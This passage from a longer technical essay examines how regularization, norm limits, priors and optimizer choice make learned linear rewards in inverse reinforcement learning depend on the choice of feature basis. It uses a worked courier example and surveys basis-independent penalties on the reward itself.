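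Ng's logarithmic guarantee for L1 assumes that a few of the given features are enough to predict well. Specifically, it assumes that some good weight vector has only r non-zero weights, none larger than K in absolute value. The number of examples needed to come close to that vector's accuracy grows polynomially in r, K and the required precision, but only logarithmically in the number of features, so going from a thousand features to a million doubles the logarithm.

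The proof measures how many meaningfully different reward functions satisfy an L1 limit on the weights. If every feature lies between −1 and 1 and the weights have L1 norm at most B, no score can exceed B. A finite set of functions then approximates all the permitted ones, and the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to B² times the logarithm of the number of features. The algorithm needs fewer examples when there are fewer functions to tell apart. Setting B to rK is enough to include the good vector, so irrelevant features affect the bound on the number of examples only through the logarithm of the number of features.

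Ng's lower bound for rotationally invariant algorithms holds even when the answer depends only on whether one feature crosses a threshold. With n features and a permitted error rate of ε, each such algorithm needs on the order of n/ε examples for at least one problem of this kind. The proof starts from a known result in learning theory that, for any algorithm, some linear rule in n dimensions is this hard to learn. That rule may involve every feature, but Ng rotates the inputs so that the direction it depends on becomes the first axis, and the rule then involves only one feature. A rotationally invariant algorithm makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, so it needs as many examples for the one-feature rule as for the original.

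Besides the simulation with one relevant feature, Ng ran one in which three features contributed equally and another in which every feature mattered but each had half the weight of the one before. L1 again did better than L2 once there were many features, with both 100 and 200 training examples. The last simulation is the most informative for reward learning because it shows that L1 can do well when the weights fall off quickly, even if none is exactly zero.

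None of these experiments tested a target that depended on many of the given features. Suppose one relevant feature out of 1,000 has a weight of 10, as in Ng's first simulation, and someone rotates the features at random. The L2 size of the weights stays at 10, but the L1 size rises from 10 to about 250 because the rotation spreads the weight over all the new features. The number of examples in the guarantee grows with the L1 size, so most of L1 regularization's advantage disappears.

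#### Later versions of the lower bound

Ng's hard problem can differ from one algorithm to the next. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) constructed a single distribution that is hard for every method whose behaviour does not change under rotations and reflections. These methods need on the order of d² examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. Convolutional networks process neighbouring inputs together, so they rely on how the inputs are arranged, and the number of examples they need does not grow with d.

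Noise makes the gap last longer. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, considered a target that equals one of d features plus random noise. Without noise, ordinary least squares finds the right feature once the data vary in every direction. With noise of variance σ² and m complete rounds of d examples, the expected error of any rotation-invariant method is at least

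((d − 1)/d) × σ²/(σ² + m),

on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. With 1,000 features and noise as large as the signal, the error is at least 0.50 after 1,000 examples and at least 0.10 after 9,000. Ghosh and colleagues, whose rates for the logit model have the same form, also ran a simulation with 50 features, five of them relevant, and 1,000 recorded choices. A method tied to the given features again had the lower error.

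Warmuth and colleagues explain the bound by averaging over rotations. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same expected error on every rotated version of a problem, so its expected error on the original is at least the average error of the best possible method that has no information about which rotation was applied. This assumes that the inputs are distributed symmetrically in all directions and so carry no information about which axes matter. The same reasoning applies to other families of transformations under a corresponding assumption. Making a method less sensitive to the choice of features therefore sacrifices some accuracy if the analyst chose the features well.

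### Are the given features special in practice?

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) compared tree-based methods with neural networks on real classification datasets with numerical features, before and after randomly rotating the features. The tree-based methods did better on the original data, but the neural networks did better after the rotations. The ResNets, which are rotationally invariant, were the only networks whose performance the rotations did not affect. The paper concludes that such data have a natural basis, in which columns such as age and weight each mean something on their own. Removing the less important half of the features before rotating made performance drop less, which suggests that rotations hurt partly by mixing useful columns with useless ones.

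The experiment tested predictions of recorded outcomes, and it didn't test L1 penalties. But it shows that the columns people choose to record can contain information that some methods can't use after a rotation. The same may be true of reward features if the analyst lists things people mention when explaining their choices.

It is less obvious for features learned by a neural network. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies rewards inferred from pairwise comparisons, using the same kind of model as for the courier. If only k of d weights are non-zero, the best achievable error after n comparisons is of order k log(d/k)/n, compared with d/n without sparsity. With 2,048 features and 100 non-zero weights, these are roughly 300/n and 2,048/n, ignoring constants. L1 comes close to the better rate if the relevant features are not too strongly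 correlated with the others.

This error is the average squared mistake in the scores on the recorded comparisons. In the courier's district, all the consistent weights have zero error, including those that lead to different predictions for the test choice. Yao and colleagues also bound the error in the weights themselves, but only under a condition that the courier's record does not meet, because quiet kilometres and parks vary in exact proportion.

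They then trained reward models on human judgements of chatbot responses. Each model scored a response with a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer of a language model. In one experiment, the language model stayed fixed and had 2,048 such numbers. Adding an L1 penalty improved accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%. When they trained the whole model, the improvement was 0.9%.

The baseline had no penalty, so these gains may come from shrinking the weights in general rather than from sparsity. Comparing L1 with L2, or refitting after a random rotation of the last layer, would help separate the two. On one dataset, the fitted reward used about 4.5% of the features (about 90) with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (about 150) with 3,200. The researchers reduced the penalty as the data grew, so the count reflects the amount of data as well as people's preferences. It doesn't measure how many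 things people care about, especially since nobody designed the individual features to correspond to anything a person might value.

### Speed and distance, or speed and travel time

Designers face the same choice when they describe each of the courier's routes by average speed and distance, or by average speed and travel time. Travel time is distance divided by speed, which isn't a linear combination of the two, so the two lists can express different linear rewards. On a 5 km trip, going from 10 to 20 km/h saves 15 minutes, while going from 20 to 40 km/h saves only 7.5. A courier who wants to save time benefits more from the first change, but a reward that is linear in speed and distance gives the second change twice the value of the first. If the trips vary enough, the designers can test which list fits better.

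If they use logarithms, the lists become two bases for the same set of rewards, because

log time = log distance − log speed.

When the features are base-2 logarithms, an increase of 1 means that a quantity doubles. Suppose every recorded choice is between two routes of equal length, one twice as fast as the other, and the courier takes the faster one 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). If the features are speed and distance, the faster route differs from the slower one by (1, 0), and both L1 and L2 give the weights (2, 0). If the features are speed and travel time, the difference is (1, −1). L2 then gives the weights (1, −1), while under L1 the weights (2, 0), (0, −2) and any weighted average of the two are tied.

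The courier now chooses between two routes that allow the same speed, one twice as long as the other. The designer who used speed and distance predicts that the courier will take each route half the time. The designer who used speed and travel time predicts that the courier will take the shorter route 73% of the time under L2, and between 50% and 88% of the time under L1. The predictions differ because a zero weight means something different in each list. When the features are speed and distance, a zero weight on distance means that the courier doesn't mind a longer trip at the same speed, even though it takes more time. If travel time replaces distance, a zero weight on speed means that only travel time matters.

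A designer who expects some weights to be zero should therefore choose features for which that expectation is plausible. If the courier earns a fixed amount per delivery, the designer has reason to expect that speed has little value apart from the time it saves, which favours using speed and travel time as the features. Without such a reason, the designer can fit both lists and report the choices on which their predictions differ.

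Better still, the designer can record some choices between equally fast routes of different lengths. If the courier takes the shorter route 88% of the time when it is half as long as the other, the two kinds of choice together determine the reward. The weights are (2, −2) on speed and distance, or (0, −2) on speed and travel time. With a small enough penalty, the designer will then conclude that this courier cares about time, whichever list and norm they use.

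## Norm bounds, priors and training procedures that act as penalties

In every example so far, the analyst adds λ × size(w) to the misfit. Setting λ to zero doesn't necessarily remove the dependence on the features, because many reward-learning methods favour small weights in other ways. They cap the length of the weights, start from a prior distribution centred on zero, or begin training at zero and stop at the first good fit. All of these depend on the numerical size of the weights, which changes with the basis even when the reward doesn't.

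### A limit on the length of the weights

Many methods require ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. This limit can affect the direction of the weights a method chooses, even when the courier never errs and doubling all the weights would therefore change none of the courier's choices. Maximizing the margin within the limit gives the same direction as finding the shortest weights that reach a fixed margin.

In the logit model, the limit also affects the fit. Fitting the courier's record perfectly requires a score of 5 on pairs that differ by one quiet kilometre and two parks. With quiet road in kilometres, the shortest weights that give this score have length √5, or about 2.24, so the limit excludes every perfect fit. The best permitted weights are about (0.45, 0.89), which predict that the courier takes the recorded route 90% of the time instead of 99.3%. An L2 penalty with a suitable λ would give the same weights.

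When quiet road is measured in 100 m stretches, the shortest weight vector that fits perfectly has a length of 0.49, so the limit allows a segment of perfect fits, with rewards per park from −0.76 to 0.95. On the test choice (one more quiet kilometre, one park fewer), these fits give scores from 2.1 to 7.3, so they all predict that the courier will probably accept. The weights learned with quiet road measured in kilometres give a score of −0.45 and predict a refusal.

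### Gradient descent from zero

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, always in the direction that reduces the misfit fastest. For the courier, with a squared error in the log-odds, each step is

w ← w + α(5 − w·Δφ)Δφ,

where α sets the step size. Every step is a multiple of Δφ = (1, 2). With α = 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and so on towards (1, 2), which is the L2 minimum-norm solution. There is no penalty anywhere in the procedure. With more kinds of comparison, each step is a weighted sum of the recorded differences, and the only perfect fit of that form is the shortest one. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) proves this for any underdetermined least-squares problem with independent cases, provided that the steps are small enough and the starting point is itself a weighted sum of the cases, as zero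 is.

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) proves that if training starts elsewhere, it ends at the perfect fit closest to the start. If the courier's weights start at (2, −1), which scores zero on the recorded pairs, they end at (3, 1), and the predicted test choice flips. Zero is the only starting point that represents the same reward in every basis, but even from zero the path depends on the units. If quiet road is measured in units of 100 m, each step is a multiple of (10, 2) and training ends at about (4.81, 0.10) in the original units.

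Other training procedures reach other solutions. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that coordinate descent may not reach the minimum-norm solution. In the courier example, coordinate descent that fully optimizes each weight in turn fits the record after adjusting the first weight, so it stops with all the reward on whichever feature is listed first.

An analyst can also make gradient descent produce sparse weights by writing each weight as a square, w = y², and training y instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives that training from a very small starting point leads to the nonnegative solution with the smallest L1 norm. A weight written this way grows in proportion to its current size, so small differences in growth rate compound. In the kilometre basis, the logarithm of the parks weight grows twice as fast as the logarithm of the quiet weight,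 so the parks weight accounts for almost all the reward while the quiet weight is still negligible. The table gives the final weights for the courier, with the squared version starting from weights of one millionth.

| Training procedure | Result with quiet road in km | Result with 100 m units, converted to km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent from zero | (1, 2) | (4.81, 0.10) |
| Coordinate descent, quiet road first | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
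| Coordinate descent, parks first | (0, 2.5) | (0, 2.5) |
| Gradient descent on squared weights | (0.00, 2.50) | (5.00, 0.00) |

Coordinate descent is the only one of these that is unaffected by the units, but its result depends on the order of the columns.

If the courier always takes the same route from a pair, the unpenalized logit weights grow without limit. Under gradient descent, their direction approaches the one with the largest L2 margin, so the result still depends on the basis. For AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) concludes that the selected solution depends on the starting point and even on the step size. A paper that reports a reward fitted "without regularization" therefore has to name the optimizer, its settings and the features so that readers can tell which of the rewards consistent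 with the data the training would select.

### An early test with mixed features

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, presented at a conference in 2007 and put online in 2012, Neu and Szepesvári tested directly how much changing the features harms IRL. Their method looks for reward weights whose near-optimal policy matches the expert's observed choices. They compared three ways of adjusting those weights: plain gradients, natural gradients and RPROP, which adapts its step sizes. They also ran Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method, which searches for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far.

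#### How natural gradients work

A plain gradient step takes the direction that reduces the misfit most for a given change in the weights. The natural gradient takes the direction that reduces it most for a given change in the policy. In the courier's case, the policy is the probability p of taking the first route, and a small change dw in the weights changes it by

p(1 − p)Δφ·dw.

Unlike the length of dw, this is the same number in kilometres and in metres. To compute the step, Neu and Szepesvári form the matrix G = HᵀH, where H contains the derivatives of the policy with respect to the weights, and multiply the ordinary gradient by the inverse of G. They point out that with infinitely small steps, the policy follows the same path in any equivalent parametrization.

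The difference matters even if the data determine the weights. Suppose the courier's pairs differ by (1, 2) and (1, 0) equally often. If quiet road is measured in kilometres, the misfit is about 7 times as steep in its steepest direction as in its flattest. In units of 100 m, it is 102 times as steep. Plain gradient descent with a well-chosen step size therefore needs roughly fifteen times as many steps to reach the same reward with the 100 m units.

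#### The experiment

The test environment was a 10 × 10 grid. An agent tried to move in one of the four compass directions at each step and succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five essentially random features of each square, with true weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The learner saw ten trajectories of 100 steps each from the optimal policy.

Neu and Szepesvári then replaced the five features with mixtures of them, using random invertible matrices with entries between 0 and 1, which left the set of expressible rewards unchanged. In a separate test, they added noise of up to half of each feature's maximum value, which can put the true reward out of reach. The error is the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. Each cell gives the mean error, with the reported deviation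 in brackets.

| Method | Original features | Mixed features | Features with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Max-margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

Plain gradients had the lowest error with the original features, but mixing the features multiplied that error by about 23. Neu and Szepesvári say that mixing slowed the method down but that the method eventually reached good solutions. Max-margin had the highest error in all three tests, even though Neu and Szepesvári reported the best policy it found in 100 rounds. They conclude that max-margin suffers badly from mixing, but the averages support this less clearly than they support its last-place ranking. Its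 error rose by about half, and its deviation with the original features was three times its mean, so a few bad runs could have produced much of either figure.

The zero for natural gradients is a little odd, because a method that is exactly independent of the basis should do equally well with the original and the mixed features, all else being equal. The gap between 0.0051 and 0 must therefore come from something else, such as different random problems, finite step sizes or the hand-tuned learning rate.

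The experiment also measured only whether the learner reproduced the expert's policy in the same grid. Natural gradients do not determine which of several consistent rewards is correct. In the courier's district, G has no inverse, because changing the weights along the line of perfect fits doesn't affect the policy. Neu and Szepesvári use the Moore–Penrose inverse in such cases, which gives the shortest change in weights that produces the desired change in policy. Starting from zero, the courier's weights therefore move along (1, 2) in kilometres and along (10, 2) in 100 m units, as with plain gradients. Both analysts see the same path for the recorded choices but reach opposite predictions for the test choice.

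Later repeats of the mixing test are hard to find. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) compares the same family of gradient methods but focuses on the measure of misfit and a faster way to compute derivatives. It finds a likelihood-based misfit at least as good as the squared error on some typical problems. The 2007 result is still a useful demonstration, but it comes from small artificial problems and is weak evidence of how strongly current methods react to a change of features.

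### What rescaling does to a performance guarantee

Neu and Szepesvári say that they developed their method after noticing a problem with Abbeel and Ng's. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learned policy earns nearly as much of the expert's true reward as the expert does. The argument rests on one inequality. Let μ be the vector of expected feature totals under a policy, with later steps discounted. For a linear reward with true weights w*,

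|w*·μ_learner − w*·μ_expert| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ × ‖μ_learner − μ_expert‖₂.

If the true weights have a length of at most 1 and the learner matches the expert's feature totals to within ε, the learner earns at most ε less than the expert.

Neu and Szepesvári claim that this holds only if the method's scaling of the features matches the "true" one. In their example, both true weights are about 0.71. The expert's totals are (0, m), and the learner matches the second feature exactly but falls short on the first by ε. They multiply the features by λ₁ and λ₂ while keeping the weights at 0.71. The learner's reward as a share of the expert's is then

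1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(ε/m).

If m = 1 and ε = 0.01, the learner starts with 99% of the expert's reward. This share falls to −900% when λ₁/λ₂ reaches 1,000, and it has no lower limit.

The calculation is correct, but it compares two different rewards. A courier who values a quiet kilometre at 0.71 has different preferences from one who values a quiet metre at 0.71. If the analyst rescales the features without changing the reward, the transformation law divides each weight by the factor that multiplied its feature, so λ₁ and λ₂ cancel and the learner still earns 99%.

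Merely redescribing the features can still void the guarantee, because the new weights may be longer than the method assumes. Suppose the courier's true weights are 0.6 per quiet kilometre and 0.8 per park, with length 1. If the learner matches the expert's totals to within 0.1, its reward falls short of the expert's by at most 0.1. If the analyst records quiet road in units of 10 km, the weights become (6, 0.8), with length about 6.05. The same tolerance now allows an error of a whole quiet kilometre, so the shortfall can reach about 0.6. An analyst who still assumes a length of at most 1 would wrongly conclude that the shortfall is at most 0.1.

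Neu and Szepesvári's practical warning therefore still applies, though for a different reason. A limit on the length of w* implies that an error of one unit in any feature reduces the total reward by at most a fixed amount, and whether this is plausible depends on the units. The problem disappears if the learner matches every feature total exactly, since an exact match in one basis is an exact match in all of them. However, according to Arora and Doshi, Abbeel and Ng point out that matching the totals may not give an accurate reward, because the totals are based on the policy.

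### Gaussian and Laplace priors

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before the analyst sees any data, and update it with the record. The most probable weights afterwards minimize

−log P(record | w) − log prior(w).

The first term is the logit misfit, summed over the recorded choices. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the second term is the sum of w²/(2τ²) plus a constant, which is an L2 penalty with λ = 1/(2τ²). A Laplace prior with scale b, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, gives the sum of |w|/b plus a constant, which is an L1 penalty with λ = 1/b.

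The effect of the units is easier to judge when the penalty is written as a prior. Suppose τ = 1 for both of the courier's weights. If quiet road is measured in kilometres, the analyst assumes a 50% chance that a kilometre of quiet road matters more to the courier than a park, whether the courier likes or dislikes them. Measuring quiet road in stretches of 100 m, with the same τ, raises that chance to 94%. An analyst who has an opinion about quiet roads and parks can decide which of these chances is closer to it, but would find it hard to have an opinion about λ = 0.01.

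A Bayesian analyst can also avoid the dependence by transforming the prior to match the new features. If the weights have covariance matrix Σ in the old basis, they have covariance A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹ in the new one. A standard deviation of 1 per kilometre becomes 0.1 per 100 m, and the inferred reward stays the same. The dependence comes from applying the same default prior, in which the weights are independent and have equal variance, to whichever features are chosen.

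The most probable weights alone do not show how little the record determines. Suppose the record is long enough to fix the log-odds at exactly 5. Under the Gaussian prior with τ = 1, the probability that the courier prefers the quieter route in the test choice is 23% in the kilometre basis and 95% in the 100 m basis. Widening the prior to τ = 10 changes these probabilities to 47% and 56%. Values near an even chance are reasonable because the record contains no trade-off between quiet road and parks. The most probable weights in the two bases remain (1, 2) and (4.81, 0.10), respectively, for every τ.

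Under a Laplace prior with b = 1, which corresponds to an L1 penalty, the courier's most probable weights are (0, 2.5), but the average weights are about (1.06, 1.97), close to the Gaussian answer. A Laplace prior gives any exact value, including zero, a probability of zero, so the zero weight on quiet road comes from taking the peak of the distribution. An analyst who believes that some features don't matter at all needs a prior that puts positive probability on zero.

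### Uniform priors over a ball or a cube

A uniform prior over a bounded region of weights depends on the choice of features, even though it seems to favour no reward. After a linear change of features, the prior is still uniform, but the region has a different shape. For example, a disc of weights per quiet 100 m and per park becomes an ellipse when the quiet weight is converted to kilometres, ten times as long in the quiet direction as in the parks direction. Under this prior, there is a 94% chance that a quiet kilometre matters more than a park, exactly as under the Gaussian.

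Mixing features has a stronger effect on a prior that is uniform over a cube. If the weights on quiet kilometres and parks are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, there is a 25% chance that both have more than half their maximum magnitude. If the weights on the sum and difference of the two features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1 instead, the weights on quiet kilometres and parks are distributed over a diamond, and that chance is zero.

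These priors can give the same answers as a penalty. Suppose the analyst averages all the weights in the region that fit the courier's record. Those weights lie on a line. If the region is a large enough disc centred on zero, the part of the line inside it has its midpoint at the line's closest point to zero, so the average is (1, 2), the L2 minimum-norm solution. If the region is a large enough square, the average is (0, 2.5), the L1 solution. In 100 m units, the disc and the square again give the L2 and L1 answers for that basis.

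#### A current example from robotics

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot arm that learns from demonstrations and then asks a person to compare pairs of movements. They assume a linear reward with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, and their standard baseline uses a uniform prior over that ball. When the arm carries a cup of coffee, the relevant features are the horizontal distances to a laptop and a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup is. Uprightness has no unit, but the distances could be in metres or centimetres. Unless the researchers rescale the features, a one-metre change counts as comparable to one full unit of uprightness if distances are in metres, but a one-centimetre change does if they are in centimetres. Rescaling requires them to choose a reference distribution.

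The proposed method replaces the norm ball with a prior that varies by feature. The prior keeps the information from the demonstrations about features the person attended to, is flat for relevant features the person neglected, and concentrates near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. Over 20 simulated set-ups, this improved the reward of the chosen movements by 13.0% over the baseline after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The prior also helped significantly in a study with 12 people.

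The part of this prior near zero depends on units, but the flat part doesn't, because a constant density remains constant after rescaling. The strength of the part near zero comes from the median precision (one divided by the variance) of the weights that were learned well from the demonstrations. Switching the distance to an irrelevant object from metres to centimetres, with everything else the same, would weaken the pull on that object's reward per metre by a factor of 10,000.

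In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose at first and then fell when the robot told the person to attend only to that feature. Merker and colleagues explain that the answers increased the feature's weight, so the well-taught weights had to shrink to keep the weight vector's length within the limit of 1. How much they must shrink depends on the units. A weight of 0.8 per metre leaves a length of at most 0.6 for all the other weights together. In centimetres, the same preference has a weight of 0.008, which leaves almost the full length of 1 for the others.

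The prior matters less when comparisons are more informative. In a kitchen test with a knife, all the methods, including one that asked random questions, behaved similarly when the neglected feature was whether the blade pointed at a cat. The available movements varied widely in that feature, so many pairs differed in it. Movements that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were rarer, and the baseline did worse when the robot had to learn about the distance to one of them.

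### Equal treatment of rewards and of policies

Lazzati and Metelli found a further problem with uniform priors, which can make some policies more probable than others before the analyst has seen any behaviour. This can happen even when every action in every state has its own reward. A common prior makes each of these rewards uniform between −1 and 1, so the possible rewards form a cube with one dimension per state-action pair. Each policy is optimal in some part of the cube, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that these parts can differ in size, which makes the policies with larger parts more probable.

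The proof uses a problem with two states and two actions, like that of a courier who works in one of two districts. In district 1, the courier can stay, for a reward of a per day, or move permanently to district 2, which has two daily rounds with rewards b and c. A very patient courier cares only about the long-run daily reward, so the reward on the day of the move doesn't matter. Staying in district 1, and choosing the first round if ever in district 2, is optimal when a ≥ b ≥ c. The three rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, so this policy is optimal with probability 1/6. The other policy that stays has the same probability, and each of the two that move has probability 1/3. With no bias, each policy would have probability 1/4. Moving is more probable because district 2 offers two chances of a good reward.

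If people choose probabilistically, the cube also contains a larger set of rewards that explain indecisive choices than decisive ones. With a single state and two actions, the cube is a square, and the difference between the two rewards must equal the log-odds of the choice. The rewards that satisfy this form a line segment. Lazzati and Metelli compute its length, measured along one axis, as 2 for an even choice and about 1.31 for a choice of one third against two thirds. By the same formula, the length reaches zero at log-odds of 2, so no reward in the square explains someone who picks one option more than 88% of the time, such as a courier who does so 99.3% of the time.

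An analyst cannot simply remove the cube, because the average over all consistent rewards is undefined without some limit. Lazzati and Metelli show that minimizing the worst possible loss can also fail without a limit, because that loss is then infinite for every policy. They also prove that for experts who never err, the bias averages out over environments with random transitions between states, but this doesn't help an analyst who studies one courier in one city.

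#### A prior that treats policies equally

Their replacement prior is uniform over a different set of rewards. It limits the long-run value of each state and how much the person would lose by departing from the best action there, both of which depend on the rewards, rather than limiting each reward directly. For an expert who never errs, the proof that this prior treats all deterministic policies equally has three steps.

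1. For a given optimal policy, a list of state values and losses determines every reward, and the rewards determine that list.
2. The conversion from the list to the rewards stretches volumes by a factor that depends on the policy. The limit on the values includes a correction that cancels this factor.
3. Every policy then has the same volume. With two states and two actions it is 4C₁²C₂², where C₁ and C₂ are the limits on the values and the losses.

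For an expert who never errs, the average reward over the consistent part of the new set is, after rescaling, 1 for each action the expert took and 0 for the other actions in the states the expert visited. For a logit-type expert, the average reward is the logarithm of the probability of each action.

These formulas contain no features, so changing kilometres to metres has no effect. But without features, the method cannot carry information from one kind of choice to another. If the analyst treats each pair of routes as a separate state, the test choice is a state the courier never visited. Lazzati and Metelli's estimators give every action in such a state the same reward, so the two routes tie. In their simulations, the resulting policies tend to repeat the demonstrated actions, even in a new environment where the arrow actions move the agent in the opposite direction.

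The prior also depends on the environment and the list of states and actions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a prior built for one environment can be biased in another. Splitting one state into two also changes the prior. If the courier can either detour through the market square or not, half of the policies include the detour. If the analyst records the square by day and by night as two states, only a quarter of the policies include the detour at both times. Lazzati and Metelli use their prior only as a tool for choosing an average and don't claim that people's rewards follow it. But treating all policies equally is still an assumption, and its meaning depends on how finely the analyst divides the city into states.

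## Penalties on the reward function instead of the weights

The penalties, limits and default priors described so far act on the weights, which change with the feature basis. But a route's reward, or an average of such rewards, is the same whether the analyst writes it with kilometres, metres or an amenity index. An analyst can therefore remove the dependence on the basis by penalizing the rewards instead of the weights.

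### The average squared reward

Choose a reference distribution μ over cases and penalize the average squared reward,

E_μ[r²] = E_μ[(w·φ)²] = wᵀΣw, where Σ = E_μ[φφᵀ].

The diagonal entries of the matrix Σ are the features' mean squares over μ, and the off-diagonal entries are the mean products of pairs of features. Only differences in reward affect the courier's choices, so here μ is a distribution over pairs of routes and φ is the difference between the two routes' features. The penalty is then the mean square of the log-odds that the model predicts for those pairs.

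If φ′ = Aφ with A invertible, the weights become A⁻ᵀw and the matrix becomes Σ′ = E_μ[Aφφᵀ Aᵀ] = AΣAᵀ. Hence

w′ᵀΣ′w′ = wᵀA⁻¹(AΣAᵀ)A⁻ᵀw = wᵀΣw.

A given reward function has the same penalty in every basis, so λ needs no adjustment when the basis changes. The full matrix corrects for both the units of the features and mixtures of them, while standardization corrects only for units because it uses only each feature's own spread.

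Copying a feature has no effect either, because it changes neither the set of possible rewards nor their penalties. Splitting a state is also harmless. If the analyst splits the market square into day and night states, the two share the square's old probability under μ, so the penalty for rewarding the square at both times no longer doubles.

If the analyst splits a parks feature into large and small parks, rewarding all parks equally still has the same penalty. But the longer feature list can also express new rewards, and one of those may have a smaller penalty.

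### The reference distribution breaks the tie

The courier's record fixes c·w = 5, with c = (1, 2). If Σ is invertible, the consistent weights with the smallest penalty are

w = 5Σ⁻¹c / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

Suppose the two features are uncorrelated over μ and both have a mean square of 1. The solution is then (1, 2), and in the test choice the model gives the courier a 27% chance of taking the route with one more quiet kilometre and one fewer park. If the mean squares are instead 1/3 for quiet kilometres and 2 for parks, the solution is (3, 1) and the chance is 88%. Each analyst can now rewrite the features without changing the answer, but the two analysts disagree as much as the earlier pair who used kilometres and 408-metre units.

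Using only the demonstrated differences as μ doesn't break the tie between consistent weights. Every difference is then c, so Σ = ccᵀ and the penalty is (c·w)², which is 25 for all of these weights. A large λ still shrinks the score on the recorded pairs.

The penalty selects the reward that makes the courier as close to indifferent as possible over μ while still fitting the record. If μ contains only the test choice, it selects (5/3, 5/3), under which the courier accepts half the time. This prediction is sensible for a trade-off nobody has observed, but it comes from the choice of μ and is not evidence that the courier values a quiet kilometre and a park equally.

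The small city with six routes shows how much the correlations in Σ can matter. For each of the city's three reference distributions, the table compares L2 after standardization with the penalty on the mean squared difference in reward between two randomly drawn routes.

| Reference distribution | L2 after standardization | Test score | Squared reward differences | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
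| Demonstrated routes | (2.5, 1.25) | 1.25 | any consistent weights | any value |
| All possible routes | (0.44, 2.28) | −1.83 | (0.61, 2.19) | −1.58 |
| Random traveller | (4, 0.5) | 3.5 | (10, −2.5) | 12.5 |

Over all possible routes, taking account of the correlation between the features moves the answer only slightly.

The answer changes drastically for the random traveller, who only ever takes the routes (1, 0) and (2, 4). Both routes earn a reward of 10 under the weights (10, −2.5), so the penalty is zero, even though under this reward parks are bad and the courier will almost certainly accept the test choice. An analyst who uses this penalty needs a reference distribution that varies in every direction in which the reward will later be used to compare options.

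### Shrinking fitted values in regression

Ham and Rothman apply the same idea to linear regression, using the recorded cases as the reference distribution. Their method, fitted value shrinkage, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared distances between the fitted values and the average outcome. The solution moves each least-squares fitted value towards that average, multiplying the distance between them by 1/(1 + λ).

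Fitted value shrinkage uses the same factor in every direction, whereas ridge regression shrinks more in directions where the data vary little, so fitted value shrinkage does less to stabilize weights that the data barely identify. In the earlier example with pairs that differed by (1, 2) and (1, 2.1), a tiny change in the second log-odds value flipped the test score from +2 to −1. If the analyst shrinks the recorded scores towards zero with λ = 1, the same change still flips the test score, from +1 to −0.5.

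The best amount of shrinkage depends on the strength of the signal. Let S be the sum of squared deviations of the true expected outcomes from their average, σ² the noise variance and q the rank of the data matrix. Ham and Rothman show that the ideal factor is

S / (S + σ²(q − 1)).

When there are more cases than columns, they estimate it from the F statistic that compares the full model with a constant-only model. An invertible change of features does not affect that statistic.

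In simulations with 300 cases and 75, 150 or 250 columns, fitted value shrinkage generally did better than ridge and the lasso when the signal was strong, but slightly worse when it was weak. Another simulation included three categorical variables with five levels each. Ridge, the lasso and three versions of the group lasso did well under the original coding, in which many true weights were zero. After a change of reference categories, they generally did worse than fitted value shrinkage, whose results stayed the same.

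A third simulation replaced 150 columns with random rotations of them. The lasso did best on the original columns and ridge second best, but after the rotation both did worse than ordinary least squares. Ridge's decline seems odd because a pure rotation doesn't affect an L2 penalty. It probably happened because Ham and Rothman standardized the columns before fitting ridge, and because their rotation also mixed in the constant column, which ridge leaves unpenalized. The lasso's lead on the original columns illustrates a drawback of basis-independent penalties, which cannot benefit from an analyst's well-chosen features.

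When there are more columns than cases, many weight vectors give the same fitted values, and Ham and Rothman take the one with the smallest L2 norm. This doesn't affect their target, the expected outcome for the recorded cases. It would affect the courier's test choice, because which weight vector is smallest again depends on the units.

Arnold Zellner's g-prior, a default prior for Bayesian regression, leads to a similar penalty. It gives the weights a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance gσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where the rows of X are the recorded cases, σ² is the noise variance, and g sets the width of the prior. The negative logarithm of this prior is, up to a constant, the sum of squared fitted values divided by 2gσ². The posterior mean of the weights is the least-squares weights times g/(1 + g), so g plays the role of 1/λ. Changing the features changes X, and the covariance adjusts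 exactly as needed for the prior to describe the same beliefs.

For the courier, XᵀX has no inverse, and the prior is flat along the line of consistent weights. An analyst could instead build the prior from a broader μ, with covariance gΣ⁻¹. If g = 1 and both mean squares are 1, this is the earlier Gaussian prior in the kilometre basis, which gave a 23% probability that the courier prefers the quieter route in the test choice. With mean squares of 1/3 and 2, the probability is 89%. As before, widening the prior brings both probabilities close to 50%.

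### Squared rewards in imitation learning

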